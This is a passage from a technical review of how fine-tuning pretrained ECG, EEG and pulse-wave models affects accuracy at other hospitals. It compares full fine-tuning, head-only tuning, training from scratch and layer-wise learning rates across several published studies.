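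Boursier and Flammarion question how long the protection lasts. Their network had to learn one new feature from 4,000 records, each with 500 inputs, while keeping 20 pretrained features. They measured distortion as the error on the original task after refitting the output layer. Head-first tuning did well at the start of training but ended with about as much distortion as ordinary full fine-tuning. When a feature is missing, the best output layer compensates by putting the wrong weights on the other features. Full fine-tuning then has to change those weights, and the pretrained features change with them. The two-input example had no missing feature, so full fine-tuning had no error to correct.

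Updating the pretrained layer much more slowly than the head preserved the old features and still learned the new one. Under idealised conditions, including a head that adapts infinitely fast, Boursier and Flammarion prove that the number of records needed to learn the new feature grows with the number of inputs, regardless of how many features the network already has. Learning all 21 features from scratch would take at least on the order of 21 times as many records. But on one of their image datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that tuning the head first worked better than giving it a higher learning rate, so neither method is always better.

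Distortion does not always make full fine-tuning worse than head-only tuning. In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) repeated one of Kumar and colleagues' 2022 comparisons, fine-tuning a network on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and testing it on photographs from another collection (STL). Kumar and colleagues had found head-only tuning more accurate, at 85.1% against 82.4%. Trivedi and colleagues found full fine-tuning ahead on both of their shifted test sets, by 3.5 and 7.7 percentage points. Both teams used the same network design, pretrained on ImageNet, so the result evidently depends on training details. But when Trivedi and colleagues fine-tuned on drawings, full fine-tuning was far behind on shifted images, at 45% against 80%. It was also 13 points behind on new drawings, and they suspect that the fully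 fine-tuned network had learned shortcuts.

Kumar and colleagues expected fine-tuning to do more harm as pretrained models improved. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. Full fine-tuning strongly distorted the deep features of the model that performed worst on shifted images. Stronger models kept a similarity of at least 0.9 to their pretrained features, where 1 means identical. Feature similarity does not measure accuracy, but a model that changes little should lose little of what it learned before.

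### When full fine-tuning should help everywhere

Preserving pretrained features is worthwhile only if they suit the task. Suppose the pretrained feature in the two-input example is $x_1 + 0.5x_2$, and that $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently and equally at the hospital. Head-only tuning learns $v = 1.2$. The correct answer is 1 both for a patient with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ and for one with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, but the model predicts 1.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second. Full fine-tuning gets both right, at this hospital and at every other. If $x_2$ were always 0 at the hospital, full fine-tuning could not correct the feature. Which of the two arguments applies therefore depends on how good the features are and on whether local patients vary in the ways that patients elsewhere do.

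Kumar and colleagues tested both conditions. With features from an older, weaker pretraining method, full fine-tuning scored 71% on shifted images and head-only tuning scored 66%. When the shifted images closely resembled the training images, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and head-only tuning scored 82.7%.

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, reach a similar conclusion for a simpler linear network, in which each input has its own weights. They prove that no starting configuration lets the network both make full use of the pretrained features and be fully free to select a few important ones. A network that mostly reused the pretrained features did best when pretraining had found the right ones and the new task used all of them. If pretraining had too little data to recover the features accurately, a network that adapted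 more could do better, even though the two tasks used the same features. Their theory covers new data of the same kind as the fine-tuning data, so it bears on feature quality but not directly on a change of hospital.

Device differences are another reason to change the pretrained layers, because they alter the signal before it reaches the network. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, adapted a network to tissue images from a new hospital, where lighting differed. Accuracy there was 86.2% without tuning, 90.1% after tuning the last layer, 92.3% after tuning all layers, and 95.6% after tuning only the first layer. These scores don't show whether the network lost accuracy at the old hospitals.

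The other hospital may also be more similar to the training data than the theory assumes. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) suggests that in eICU, which has 208 hospitals, almost every test hospital resembles at least one in the training data. Pooled fine-tuning records from a regional network would then cover most directions. Records from a single specialist unit are closer to those of the hospital where $x_2$ is always 0.

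### Predictions that evidence can test

The accounts predict different results when researchers compare full fine-tuning with head-only tuning on the same labelled records:

| Account | New patients at the tuning hospital | Patients elsewhere | More labels from the same hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Full fine-tuning does worse | Full fine-tuning does worse | The gap closes in both places |
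| Site features | Both methods can do well | Both methods can lose accuracy | Little help if the misleading link remains |
| Distortion | Full fine-tuning does as well or better | Full fine-tuning does worse, most of all for patients unlike the local ones | Little help unless they add new kinds of patients |
| Useful adaptation | Full fine-tuning does better | Full fine-tuning does better | The gain holds or grows |

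Other comparisons can separate the causes further. Breaking the link between device and diagnosis in the training data should reduce harm from site features but not distortion. Training the pretrained layers more slowly should reduce distortion but can't stop a head from using the device to predict the diagnosis. A network trained from scratch can overfit or learn site features, but it has no pretrained features to distort. Leinonen and colleagues trained two kinds of network on one source of ECGs at a time. Macro-AUROC at the other sources was on average 0.001 to 0.134 lower than the estimate for the training source, depending on the network and the source, so a drop between hospitals is not by itself evidence of distortion.

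*EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) found that full fine-tuning scored below a frozen network with a new output layer in 28 of 109 comparisons. One model, EEGPT, lost an average of 5.1 points, while another, CBraMod, gained 5.9. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to distortion, but it did not test fitting the output layer first or tuning only some layers, and without those comparisons the cause is easy to misjudge. On one task, full fine-tuning lowered EEGPT's score from 53.6 to 34.0. In the distortion theory, full fine-tuning normally fits the training task better than tuning only the output layer, so such a large drop on that same task could just as well come from overfitting or too high a learning rate.

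## Do fine-tuned models do worse at other hospitals?

Fine-tuned models usually score lower at other hospitals than at the one that supplied the labels, but so do models trained from scratch. Two of the studies below tested both kinds of model at other hospitals, and in both the fine-tuned models mostly still scored higher. There is little evidence on whether fine-tuning makes a pretrained model worse for patients at other hospitals than it was before.

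### The test the question needs

A full test would take labelled records from hospital A, train several models on them, and score all the models on the same patients at hospital B. Each comparison at hospital B isolates one effect:

| Fine-tuned model compared with | What a difference at hospital B means |
|---|---|
| A model trained from scratch on A's records | Pretraining helps or harms B's patients |
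| The pretrained model with only a new output layer | Changing the pretrained layers helps or harms them |
| The unadapted pretrained model | Training on A's records helps or harms them |

We can't answer any of these questions from the drop in score from A to B. Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues (2025), in *BenchECG and xECG*, trained networks to rank people by risk of death, using ECGs from 233,770 patients in Brazil, then tested them on hospital patients in Boston. Their score was the concordance index, the probability that the model gives the higher risk to whichever of two patients dies first, so 0.5 is chance. A recurrent network trained from scratch scored 0.650 in Brazil and 0.630 in Boston, a drop of 0.020. The score of the fully fine-tuned ECG-JEPA fell six times as far, from 0.827 to 0.706. But ECG-JEPA still ranked the Boston patients much better, so a hospital that chose the model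 with the smaller drop would have chosen the worse one.

### Learning curves at home and elsewhere

Yu, Tao and colleagues (*CardioLoom*, 2026) measured how scores at other hospitals change as one hospital adds labels. They pretrained a network on 2.8 million ECGs from Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai by matching each one to the cardiologist's written report. Then they fine-tuned it on other Zhongshan patients to recognise 45 ECG diagnoses, updating its transformer layers and output layer but freezing the convolutional layers that process the signal first. For comparison, they fine-tuned two existing pretrained models, ECG-FM and DeepECG-SSL, and trained CardioLoom's architecture from random weights.

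The outside tests used seven ECG collections from China, the United States, Britain and Germany. Not every collection has labels for every diagnosis, so the outside average covers 203 combinations of diagnosis and collection. The scores are AUPRCs:

| Training patients | Zhongshan: CardioLoom | Zhongshan: from scratch | Elsewhere: CardioLoom | Elsewhere: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,637 | 0.420 | 0.206 | 0.330 | 0.197 |
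| 16,370 | 0.559 | 0.366 | 0.401 | 0.310 |
| 163,700 | 0.624 | 0.549 | 0.425 | 0.394 |

The saving in labels carried over to the other hospitals. CardioLoom fine-tuned on 16,370 patients scored slightly higher than the from-scratch network trained on 163,700, both at Zhongshan and elsewhere. The same was true with 1,637 patients against 16,370. The label efficiency ratio, counted in patients, was therefore below 0.1 in both places.

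Adding Zhongshan labels also kept improving all four networks' scores at other hospitals, so there was no sign that more training at one hospital specialised them at the others' expense. But the gains were smaller than at Zhongshan. Going from 1,637 to 16,370 patients raised CardioLoom's score by 0.139 at Zhongshan and 0.071 elsewhere, and the next tenfold increase added 0.065 and 0.024.

A rising curve doesn't rule out harm from changing the pretrained layers, because the curve for a frozen network with a new output layer might have risen faster. Yu and colleagues used frozen networks only for 11 conditions with few positive cases, and they didn't fine-tune the same models on those conditions.

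The fall in CardioLoom's average AUPRC from 0.624 to 0.425 doesn't measure lost accuracy either, because the two averages cover different sets of tasks and AUPRC depends on how common each condition is in each collection.

Two features of the study design probably exaggerate the advantage of pretraining over training from scratch. With all the labels, the from-scratch network was trained for 12,000 updates of 128 ECGs each, or about three passes through the 505,171 training ECGs, and a network that starts from random weights may need more. The baseline was also a large transformer, and much smaller networks such as S4 have matched pretrained models.

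Another concern is that the pretraining data included unlabelled ECGs from some of the "outside" collections. CardioLoom started from the weights of DeepECG-SSL, which was pretrained using the Boston data, and ECG-FM was pretrained using five of the seven collections. That exposure doesn't seem to have helped much, since ECG-FM had the lowest outside score of the three pretrained models at the two larger training sizes.

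Part of what CardioLoom learned in pretraining seems to have been specific to Zhongshan. With 1,637 training patients, it led DeepECG-SSL by 0.046 at Zhongshan but only 0.016 elsewhere. With all the labels, the lead was 0.009 at Zhongshan and 0.001 elsewhere. A network trained on one hospital's reports has probably learned that hospital's diagnostic habits as well as general knowledge of ECGs. A comparison at the developers' own hospital is therefore a poor guide for a hospital choosing between published models.

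### When the ranking survives but the threshold doesn't

The average covers 203 combinations, and results differed greatly between conditions. Heart failure with reduced ejection fraction, in which the main chamber pumps out less than 40% of its blood with each beat, transferred well by one measure but badly by another. Yu and colleagues tested it at Zhongshan, at Shanghai Tenth People's Hospital and at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They chose the cut-off for a positive result using Zhongshan validation patients and kept it the same at all three hospitals.

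| | Zhongshan | Shanghai Tenth | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ECGs with the condition | 3.2% | 1.8% | 10.3% |
| AUPRC, CardioLoom | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.677 |
| AUPRC, from scratch | 0.563 | 0.483 | 0.507 |
| Share of cases CardioLoom flagged | 68.2% | 49.8% | 43.9% |

CardioLoom's lead over the from-scratch network was larger at the two other hospitals (0.158 and 0.170) than at Zhongshan (0.127). The Shanghai Tenth result is more reliable than the Boston one, because DeepECG-SSL was pretrained on data from the same Boston hospital and Yu and colleagues didn't show that the test ECGs were absent from that data.

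However, CardioLoom missed more than half of the cases at both outside hospitals when it used the Zhongshan cut-off. Its AUPRC in Boston was almost the same as at Zhongshan, so a study that reported only AUPRC would not have shown this problem. Even the AUPRC makes the model's ranking in Boston look slightly better than it was, because the condition is three times as common there and equally good ranking should have produced a higher value.

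This loss also occurred in the network trained from scratch, which flagged only 35.3% of the Boston cases at its own Zhongshan cut-off. A fixed cut-off fails when risk scores shift between hospitals, regardless of the training method.

### Earlier results from New York

Vaid, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A foundational vision transformer improves diagnostic performance for electrocardiograms*, published an early pair of learning curves, one for the hospitals that supplied the fine-tuning labels and one for a hospital that didn't. Their model, HeartBEiT, treats the ECG as a picture. They pretrained it on 8.5 million ECGs from five New York hospitals by hiding patches of each picture and training the network to fill them in. They fine-tuned it on labels from four of the hospitals and tested it on patients at the fifth, Morningside.

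When trained to detect a weakly pumping heart on 5,114 ECGs, 1% of the training data, HeartBEiT had an AUROC of 0.86 at the four hospitals and 0.87 at Morningside. The best comparison network scored 0.84 at the four hospitals. With all 511,491 ECGs, HeartBEiT and the two convolutional comparison networks performed equally well at the four hospitals, but at Morningside HeartBEiT still did 1.1% to 4.5% better than the comparison networks.

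The results for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle, followed a similar pattern. With about 790 ECGs (1% of the data), HeartBEiT scored 0.77 at the tuning hospitals and 0.74 at Morningside, about 0.05 higher than the convolutional networks in both places. With all 78,831 ECGs, its largest advantage was 2.5% at the tuning hospitals and 3.9% at Morningside.

If these differences are real, the comparison networks need more labelled records to catch up at an outside hospital than at the home hospital, so a break-even size measured at home would be too low for patients elsewhere. The evidence for this is weak. The Morningside test set for weak pumping has 1,480 ECGs, about 390 of them positive, so the standard error of an AUROC of 0.87 is roughly 0.012, which is larger than the 1.1% lead. The published confidence interval of 0.87 to 0.87 is far too narrow for a test set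 of this size.

Morningside also supplied some of the ECGs for pretraining, which gave HeartBEiT an advantage there that it wouldn't have at a new hospital. The comparison networks had apparently been pretrained on photographs, so the experiment compares two kinds of pretraining and can't show how a network trained from scratch would have done at Morningside.

### A drop with no change to the pretrained layers

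Scores can fall sharply at another hospital even when tuning changes none of the pretrained weights, as happened with the AnyECG-Echo model. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* describes pretraining the network to match single-lead ECGs to echocardiogram reports, then freezing it and training a linear output layer for 13 findings on patients at Peking University People's Hospital in Beijing.

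The model's average AUROC over the 13 findings was 0.839 on 4,078 other Beijing patients from the same period, 0.814 on 4,523 Beijing patients from after November 2019, and 0.766 on 16,621 patients at a hospital in Tianjin, about 140 km away. Distorted features can't explain the fall of 0.074 between the first Beijing group and Tianjin, because the features were frozen.

Performance levelled off at about 6,363 labelled patients in all three test groups. Beyond that point, more labels from Beijing didn't improve performance in either Beijing or Tianjin, which is consistent with a linear layer having few weights. The study didn't test a fully fine-tuned network or one trained from scratch, so it doesn't show whether either would have done better in Tianjin.

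The model probably had more local information than its smallest training set, 100 patients, suggests. The labels come from the text of echocardiogram reports, and pretraining used the same kind of text. If the Beijing training patients were also the pretraining patients, pretraining had already included reports from thousands of people at that hospital.

Some of the fall in Tianjin comes from how the two hospitals write their reports:

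| Finding | Share in Beijing | Share in Tianjin | AUROC in Beijing | AUROC in Tianjin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak pumping | 2.8% | 8.9% | 0.924 | 0.866 |
| Enlarged left ventricle | 4.5% | 0.16% | 0.868 | 0.698 |
| Three or more enlarged chambers | 0.4% | 1.7% | 0.931 | 0.877 |
| Leaking aortic valve | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.928 | 0.639 |
| Fluid around the heart | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.728 | 0.832 |

Weak pumping was three times as common in Tianjin as in Beijing, but an enlarged left ventricle was nearly 30 times less common. This is implausible because the two conditions often occur together. Tianjin also has 289 patients with at least three of the heart's four chambers enlarged. Each of them must have at least two of the left ventricle, right ventricle and right atrium enlarged, so there should be at least 578 labels for those three chambers, but there are only 166. Doctors there evidently wrote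 that the whole heart was enlarged without listing the chambers, and the software that extracted the labels then counted the left ventricle as normal.

Those mislabelled hearts make up less than 2% of the Tianjin patients, so they can lower the AUROC for an enlarged left ventricle by at most about 0.02. The effect on the positive cases is probably larger. Only 26 patients kept the label, and they probably have a single enlarged chamber, with milder disease that is harder to detect.

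The fall for leaking aortic valves is uncertain for a different reason. The Beijing score of 0.928 is based on 17 cases, and the score had already dropped to 0.807 among later Beijing patients. Part of the apparent loss in Tianjin is therefore due to a luckily high score in Beijing. The AUROC for fluid around the heart rose by 0.104 in Tianjin, so patients elsewhere can also be easier to classify.

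### Full fine-tuning against head-only tuning

The distortion theory of Kumar and colleagues predicts that full fine-tuning can do worse than head-only tuning on patients unlike those in the tuning data. Lunelli and colleagues ran the best test of this for ECGs. They tuned five pretrained models both ways, then tested them on patients from another country. The models were ECG-JEPA, ECGFounder, ST-MEM (a transformer trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an ECG), xECG (the team's own recurrent network), and a transformer that the team pretrained in the same way as xECG.

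They tuned each model on the Brazilian ECGs for two tasks, ranking patients by risk of death and estimating their age, and repeated every run with five random seeds. In the Boston population, 36% of patients died within five years, compared with 4.7% in the Brazilian population. Each cell in the table gives the result for head-only tuning first and full fine-tuning second.

| Model | Risk of death, Brazil | Risk of death, Boston | Age error in years, Boston |
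|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.755 / 0.774 | 0.697 / 0.694 | 11.6 / 8.2 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.830 / 0.827 | 0.706 / 0.706 | 10.0 / 8.8 |
| ECGFounder | 0.817 / 0.822 | 0.683 / 0.688 | 9.3 / 9.1 |
| Transformer | 0.779 / 0.785 | 0.695 / 0.701 | 10.3 / 9.9 |
| xECG | 0.811 / 0.817 | 0.703 / 0.710 | 9.3 / 8.8 |
| Recurrent network, from scratch | 0.650 | 0.630 | 9.5 |

For the risk of death, full fine-tuning and head-only tuning performed almost equally in Boston, with full fine-tuning between 0.003 worse and 0.007 better. ST-MEM comes closest to the pattern that distortion would produce, because full fine-tuning gained 0.019 in Brazil and lost 0.003 in Boston, but that loss is within the spread between seeds.

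Full fine-tuning predicted age better for every model. Lunelli and colleagues also tested the age models on ECGs from Germany and China, and full fine-tuning had the lower relative error in all 15 combinations of model and country. The gain was large for ST-MEM and modest for the other models. The pretrained features had apparently not captured age well, and retraining them on Brazilian patients also improved them for patients in Germany and China. The paper's text and its table give different average errors for ST-MEM, 8.5 and 7.2 years, so the ordering of the methods is more reliable than the exact values.

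Whether fine-tuning beats training from scratch also depends on the fine-tuning method. On age, the fully fine-tuned models beat the from-scratch network in Boston in four of five cases, but the head-only models did so in only two. A hospital that trained only the head to protect outside patients could therefore have served them worse than if it had trained its own model from scratch.

The network trained from scratch scored 0.650 at ranking patients by risk of death, which is suspiciously low. Age is a strong predictor of death, and the same network design could estimate age to within about nine and a half years, so it should have scored higher. It was probably badly trained for the death task, so the advantage of the pretrained models is likely to be exaggerated.

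These results suggest that distortion isn't a general problem, but they come from favourable conditions. The tuning set was very large and came from a general population with a wide range of ages and diseases, so few kinds of patient in Boston would have been wholly new to the model. A large training set doesn't always prevent harm, since Kumar and colleagues found harm on photographs with training sets of similar size. In theory, the risk is greatest in a specialist unit with a few hundred similar patients, and Lunelli and colleagues didn't test a setting like that.

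### When both methods fail elsewhere

Pulse-wave recordings gave a much worse result. In *GPT-PPG*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) pretrained a transformer to predict the next second of the signal, using more than 200 million 30-second recordings from intensive care patients at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They then used more than eight million UCSF recordings, labelled by the automatic alarms of bedside monitors, to tune it to detect atrial fibrillation. They tested it on recordings that Stanford researchers had collected with wearable sensors.

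| Tuning data | Layers trained | AUROC at Stanford | AUPRC at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | All | 0.477 | 0.240 |
| UCSF | Output layers only | 0.522 | 0.266 |
| Stanford | All | 0.936 | 0.905 |

Both models tuned at UCSF were close to chance at Stanford. The frozen version scored slightly higher, but at that level the difference is weak evidence about the effect of changing the pretrained layers.

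Distortion can't be the main cause, because the frozen network failed too. The pretrained features did contain the necessary information. With the network still frozen, new output layers trained on Stanford labels reached an F1 score of 0.762 at Stanford, compared with 0.291 for those trained on UCSF labels. The output layers trained at UCSF had evidently learned a rule that didn't hold at Stanford. The alarm labels, the change of sensor and the difference between intensive care patients and the Stanford volunteers and outpatients could all have contributed.

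GPT-PPG was not usable at Stanford despite being tuned on eight million labels from UCSF. Differences between the hospitals don't fully explain this, because an earlier model called CMC, also trained on UCSF data, reached an AUPRC of 0.735 on the Stanford set. The way the GPT-PPG team tuned its model is therefore probably part of the problem. The comparison includes no test on held-out UCSF patients, so the tuned model may do poorly at UCSF too.

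### Did tuning erase anything?

Galanty and colleagues came closest to measuring forgetting. They fine-tuned one version of ECG-FM on two public collections, PTB-XL from Germany and Chapman-Shaoxing from China, and another on the same collections plus the nurses' weak labels from Amsterdam. They tested both versions on held-out public ECGs and on Amsterdam patients. The table gives F1 scores for atrial fibrillation.

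| Model | Public ECGs | Amsterdam, nurses' labels | Amsterdam, expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released ECG-FM, tuned in Boston | Not tested | Not tested | 0.523 |
| Tuned on public ECGs | 0.937 | 0.743 | 0.814 |
| Tuned on public and Amsterdam ECGs | 0.932 | 0.829 | 0.830 |

Adding the Amsterdam data lowered the F1 score on the public ECGs by 0.005 for atrial fibrillation and did not lower it for normal rhythm. The model caught more cases of atrial fibrillation, with recall rising from 0.953 to 0.968, but raised more false alarms, with precision falling from 0.921 to 0.898.

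That small drop is reassuring only for a hospital that tunes in the same way. The public ECGs stayed in the training mix throughout, so the network kept learning from them. If the team used every ECG in the two public collections, the Amsterdam segments were only about a fifth of the training data. Most hospitals would instead download a trained model and tune it on their own records alone, which should cause the most forgetting. The main comparison doesn't include a model tuned only on Amsterdam data and tested on the public ECGs.

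The Amsterdam results also show how local labels can exaggerate the benefit of local tuning. Adding Amsterdam data raised the F1 score by 0.086 when measured against the nurses' labels, but by only 0.016 when measured against the expert panel. The 0.016 gain is smaller than the spread between random seeds for the model without local data. The tuned model probably learned in part how Amsterdam nurses record heart rhythms. When experts checked the nurses' notes, 91% of the atrial fibrillation labels were right, but only 77% of the normal rhythm labels were.

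Tuning on German and Chinese ECGs raised the F1 score for atrial fibrillation in the Amsterdam patients from 0.523 to 0.814. This is the only result in these studies that compares a fine-tuned model with a released one at a hospital outside the tuning data. The released model's developers had already tuned it in Boston to recognise 17 rhythms, so this isn't a clean before-and-after test. That model caught 96.5% of the atrial fibrillation but also flagged about 200 of the 475 segments without it. Much of its low score may therefore reflect its cut-off and training labels.

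The fall from 0.937 on the public ECGs to 0.814 in Amsterdam could also be explained by the recordings and their labels. Bedside recordings are noisier than routine ECGs and often have only two leads. Pairs of physicians labelling the Amsterdam segments had a median kappa of only 0.49 for atrial fibrillation, so no model could have agreed with all of them.

Studies of other signals haven't answered this question either. In the freezing-of-gait study, fine-tuning beat the unadapted network in all six cohorts, but each test used people from the cohort that supplied the tuning data. Alchieri, Alecci and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data*, pretrained a small network called UME on about 20,700 hours of wristband recordings of skin conductance, which rises with sweating and stress, from 436 people. They then tested it on nine other datasets. Fine-tuning beat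 a frozen network in most of their experiments, but they measured this on new people, or on later recordings from the same people, within each tuning dataset. The gains therefore show that adaptation worked locally, but not whether the tuned network became worse at the tasks or devices it had handled before.

The next table shows which comparisons each study made. Every study except AnyECG-Echo also fine-tuned at least part of the pretrained network.

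| Study | Source of tuning labels | Outside test | Head-only tuning | From scratch | Unadapted model | Several training sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaid and colleagues, HeartBEiT | Four New York hospitals | A fifth New York hospital | No | No | No | Yes |
| Yu and colleagues, CardioLoom | Shanghai | China, US, Britain, Germany | On other tasks only | Yes | No | Yes |
| AnyECG-Echo | Beijing | Tianjin | Yes | No | No | Yes |
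| Lunelli and colleagues, BenchECG | Brazil | US, Germany, China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues, GPT-PPG | San Francisco | Stanford | Yes | No | No | No |
| Galanty and colleagues, ECG-FM | Germany and China, with or without Amsterdam | Amsterdam | No | No | Yes | No |
| Alchieri and colleagues, UME | Nine skin-conductance datasets | None | Yes | No | No | No |

None of the seven studies measured forgetting in the strict sense, because none tested a model on the patients it used to handle well both before and after tuning it at a single hospital. Lunelli and colleagues found that changing the pretrained layers had no effect on predicting the risk of death but improved the prediction of age. Galanty and colleagues found a negligible loss in performance under joint training.

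### Patients and hospitals the studies leave out

The biggest gap in the evidence is for small hospitals. None of these studies fully fine-tuned a pretrained network on a set as small as the 176 Brugada ECGs and then tested it on outside patients, although overfitting and distortion should both be strongest at that size. The smallest set used for fine-tuning before a test elsewhere was Vaid and colleagues' set of about 790 ECGs. The AnyECG-Echo team used as few as 100 patients, but kept the network frozen.

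Rare diseases are missing for a similar reason. Yu and colleagues included five but had no outside hospital with those diagnoses. Even their Zhongshan test set, with 108,173 ECGs, had only 11 patients with cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart, and three to five with each of the other four diseases.

The studies cover few countries and mostly test transfer in one direction. Tuning data came from China, the United States, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands. The outside tests used patients from China, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, and none from Africa or South Asia. Because Brazil appears only as a source of tuning data, no result shows how a model tuned in a rich country's teaching hospital performs there. Lunelli and colleagues tuned on a general population and tested on sicker hospital patients. The reverse direction matters for screening.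 The main evidence on it comes from the UK Biobank volunteers in Yu and colleagues' outside tests, but their results are averaged with those of hospital patients.

The seven studies also include almost no children. The Brazilian tuning data only cover patients aged 17 and over, and although the age-estimation test sets include patients as young as one, Lunelli and colleagues don't report separate results for children. The studies don't cover EEGs either, or the vital signs and blood tests of intensive care, where treatment and testing probably differ more between hospitals than they do for a ten-second ECG.

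## Which ways of adapting a model save labels without losing other populations?

Continuing a model's self-supervised pretraining on a hospital's own unlabelled records has the strongest clinical evidence for saving labels, but that evidence comes from archives of more than 100,000 patients. A hospital without such an archive has to decide how much of the network to change using its labelled records alone. No clinical study of these methods seems to have measured forgetting, so the argument that each method is safe for patients elsewhere is based on how it works, on tests with photographs, or on a few transfers of a model between two hospitals.

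### Training only the output layer

The hospital removes the old output layer, runs each labelled recording through the frozen network once and stores the resulting features. It then fits a small classifier to them, usually logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and uses validation patients to choose the strength of the penalty. If the network uses batch normalisation, it rescales its internal signals by running averages. These averages keep updating during training even when the weights are frozen, so Al-Masud and colleagues froze them too.

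Because the pretrained layers never change, the hospital can recover the original model exactly by restoring the old output layer. The new output layer can still learn patterns that don't hold at other hospitals, as the pulse-wave model tuned in San Francisco did before it failed at Stanford.

Tuning only the head often lowers accuracy at the hospital where the model was tuned. Sigfstead and colleagues used about 450 patients to train models to separate two inherited heart diseases from controls. They adapted four ECG foundation models in three ways and also trained a compact network of their own design, which processes each lead separately before combining them.

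| Method | Mean macro-AUROC | Range over the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 0.825 | 0.807–0.852 |
| All layers | 0.904 | 0.889–0.910 |
| Output layer first, then all layers | 0.898 | 0.883–0.909 |
| Compact network, from scratch | 0.911 | – |

Every foundation model did worse than the compact network when only an output layer was trained. Full fine-tuning performed about as well as the compact network, and a test set of about 97 patients is too small to distinguish 0.904 from 0.911.

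The design of the output layer also matters. When Sigfstead and colleagues replaced the linear layer with one that weighs the leads by importance, HuBERT-ECG scored 0.990 and ECGFounder 0.827. The 0.990 is hard to interpret because the paper describes the network beneath that layer as fine-tuned in one place and frozen in another.

For EEGs, the better way to adapt a model can depend on which pretrained model is used. *AdaBrain-Bench* (2025) tested two models on new people in a task with four classes of imagined movement, where guessing gives 25% accuracy. Switching from training only a linear output layer to full fine-tuning raised CBraMod's accuracy from 32.3% to 47.7% but lowered EEGPT's from 47.9% to 25.8%. A hospital that tries only one method could therefore reject a good model.

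### Fitting the output layer first

This method trains the linear layer first, then adds a second stage that trains all the weights. Sigfstead and colleagues used 50 passes at a learning rate of 0.01 for the first stage and 100 passes at 0.0001 for the second. The first stage takes very little compute and gives the hospital a head-only model for comparison.

In theory, head-first tuning protects patients who differ from the local ones, because the pretrained layers no longer have to compensate for a random output layer. On local patients, it made no useful difference in this study (0.898 against 0.904). The study included no outside hospital, so it couldn't show whether the method helps elsewhere, which is the main reason to use it. In Boursier and Flammarion's simulations, the protection faded once the network had to learn a feature that pretraining had missed.

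### Smaller learning rates for earlier layers

Al-Masud and colleagues fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.001 for the output layer, 0.0001 for the later part of the pretrained network, and 0.00001 for the earlier part. They then repeated the fine-tuning with 0.001 everywhere. Each cell gives the macro-AUROC with the reduced rates, followed by the macro-AUROC without them.

| Pretrained network | Type | PTB-XL | EchoNext | CPSC-Extra |
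|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | Transformer | 0.927 / 0.504 | 0.772 / 0.499 | 0.862 / 0.517 |
| HuBERT-ECG | Transformer | 0.915 / 0.499 | 0.792 / 0.500 | 0.876 / 0.513 |
| ECG-JEPA | Transformer | 0.940 / 0.779 | 0.817 / 0.730 | 0.897 / 0.790 |
| ST-MEM | Transformer | 0.908 / 0.891 | 0.816 / 0.751 | 0.883 / 0.853 |
| ECG-CPC | State-space | 0.949 / 0.938 | 0.831 / 0.828 | 0.898 / 0.875 |
| ECGFounder | Convolutional | 0.934 / 0.936 | 0.817 / 0.818 | 0.906 / 0.907 |
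| MERL | Convolutional | 0.925 / 0.919 | 0.822 / 0.823 | 0.873 / 0.852 |
| ECGFM-KED | Convolutional | 0.889 / 0.918 | 0.806 / 0.817 | 0.824 / 0.833 |

A study that applies one recipe to every model can make a good pretrained network such as ECG-FM look worthless.

The ablation compares reduced learning rates with a single high rate but not with a single low one, so it doesn't show that rates have to differ between layers. Sigfstead and colleagues used 0.0001 for every layer and got 0.909 from ECG-FM and 0.889 from HuBERT-ECG, so these transformers may simply need a low rate.

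Reduced learning rates can also hurt. ECGFM-KED lost 0.029 on PTB-XL, perhaps because 100 passes were too few for its slowest layers. The risk is greater with very few records. In the experiment by Jagd and colleagues, full fine-tuning collapsed on 100 to 500 intensive care stays, most likely because of a low learning rate and few updates. Keeping the output layer's learning rate high should avoid that. Al-Masud and colleagues tested only on patients from the tuning datasets, so the benefit for other hospitals is still theoretical.

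Freezing the earliest layers is the extreme form of the same idea. In *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models*, Do, Do and colleagues (2026) varied how much of ECG-FM they trained on 72,297 EchoNext ECGs to predict six echocardiogram findings. ECG-FM has a convolutional front end followed by 12 transformer blocks. Before the labelled training, the researchers continued the model's self-supervised pretraining on the EchoNext recordings.

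| Layers trained with labels | Trainable weights | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.6 million | 0.823 | 0.367 |
| Classifier and top block | 13.1 million | 0.840 | 0.398 |
| Classifier and top 5 blocks | 41.5 million | 0.850 | 0.417 |
| Classifier and top 9 blocks | 69.8 million | 0.851 | 0.426 |
| Classifier and all 12 blocks | 91.1 million | 0.850 | 0.430 |
| Everything, including the front end | 91.5 million | 0.848 | 0.420 |
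| Classifier and low-rank adapters | 1.2 million | 0.820 | 0.352 |
| Convolutional network, from scratch | 9.7 million | 0.825 | 0.383 |

Training the top five blocks gave nearly all of the gain in AUROC. When only a new classifier was trained, the pretrained network did no better than a fairly ordinary convolutional network trained from scratch. Both results come from a very large labelled set, so they don't show how many blocks a hospital with 500 ECGs should train.

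### Averaging the weights before and after tuning

After fine-tuning, the hospital mixes each weight with its pretrained value:

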